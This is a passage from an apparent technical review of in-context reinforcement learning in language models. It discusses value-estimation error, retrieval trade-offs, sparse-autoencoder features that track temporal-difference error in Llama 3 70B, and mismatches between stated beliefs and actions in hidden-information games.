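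$$\hat Q(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i \Big( \big[Q_{\pi_i}(s_i,a) - Q_{\pi_i}(s,a)\big] + \big[Q_{\pi_i}(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)\big] + \epsilon_i \Big)$$

The first bracket is the error from using a state that is similar but not the same. The second is the error from using returns that an older policy earned. The last term, $\epsilon_i$, is noise in the return. Retrieving more records averages out the noise but brings in less similar states. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and ten records cover three actions about equally, each action's average has a standard error of nearly 0.6, which is large enough to put many actions in the wrong order.

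*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives indirect evidence of this trade-off. On two text games, the agent did well when the program retrieved between 8 and 14 records, and worse with fewer or more. Scores also became erratic when the program compared states by embeddings (vectors meant to capture a text's meaning) instead of by the words they share. Yibo Li and colleagues think the embeddings treated different places with similar descriptions as the same state. Both experiments measured game scores, so they show that better retrieval helps but don't show how accurate the values were.

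None of these papers measured how often a frozen model with past experience in its prompt ranks the actions in a state correctly. The chain would be enough to test this, because it has only 24 state-action pairs and a short program can calculate their exact values for any policy. A researcher could give a model a set of past episodes, name the policy that the agent will follow, and ask for all 24 values. Comparing the answers with the exact values would show whether the model ranks the actions correctly and how far off its estimates are. Repeating the test with a different policy would show whether the model takes the policy into account.

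### Signals inside the model

A model that states poor values might still compute something like a value internally. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such signals in Llama 3 70B. They searched mainly for the temporal-difference error, the amount by which a Q-learning target differs from the current estimate:

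$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b) - Q(s, a)$$

When the agent on the chain first learns that moving right from state 3 leads to a state worth 1, this error is 0.8. It falls to 0 once the estimate reaches 0.8.

The main task had two left-or-right choices in a row, with a reward only after the second. Llama played 30 episodes with its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt, though the program chose at random in the first seven. The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model predicted the large model's choices better than a model that used only immediate rewards, and far better than one that repeated earlier choices.

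Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few features, which are often easier to interpret. One feature, in a layer about 40% of the way through the model, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Its activation also rose sharply when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the actions midway through the game.

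A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers chose this feature because it had the highest correlation of the many they examined. The stronger evidence is that when they switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not have that effect on its choices. When the researchers forced the chosen feature to a negative value, other features also became less correlated with the Q-values.

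In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a 5×5 grid. It predicted the same moves better with true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so the rewards affected its predictions, unlike in many of Kwon and colleagues' action-prompting tests. Some features had correlations of 0.75 or more with the agent's temporal-difference errors, and switching off four of them made the predictions clearly worse.

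These experiments are good evidence that a frozen model can carry signals that resemble those used in reinforcement learning, and that these signals affect its choices in small tasks. They do not show that the signals are accurate enough to use for choosing actions, and a prompt may not elicit them. *Represented but Not Used* found a similar gap between a model's internal values and its choices.

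Stated estimates and actions can also disagree. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion weights play five games with hidden information, such as simple forms of poker. At every decision, a separate prompt asked the model what it believed the opponent was hiding. When the models had no memory of earlier games, their stated beliefs differed from the correct probabilities against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy by an average of 0.25 to 0.29 in total variation distance. Saying 50–50 when the correct odds are 75–25 would be an error of 0.25.

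The models' actions followed these beliefs only loosely. Where a model's action changed with the situation, the probability that it was a best response to the stated belief exceeded chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, and fell 0.04 below chance for OLMo. Kingston and colleagues measured beliefs, not state-action values, and they note that the model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated. A value-prompting program avoids this mismatch by taking the action with the highest estimate, so the quality of its choices depends entirely on whether the estimates rank the actions correctly.
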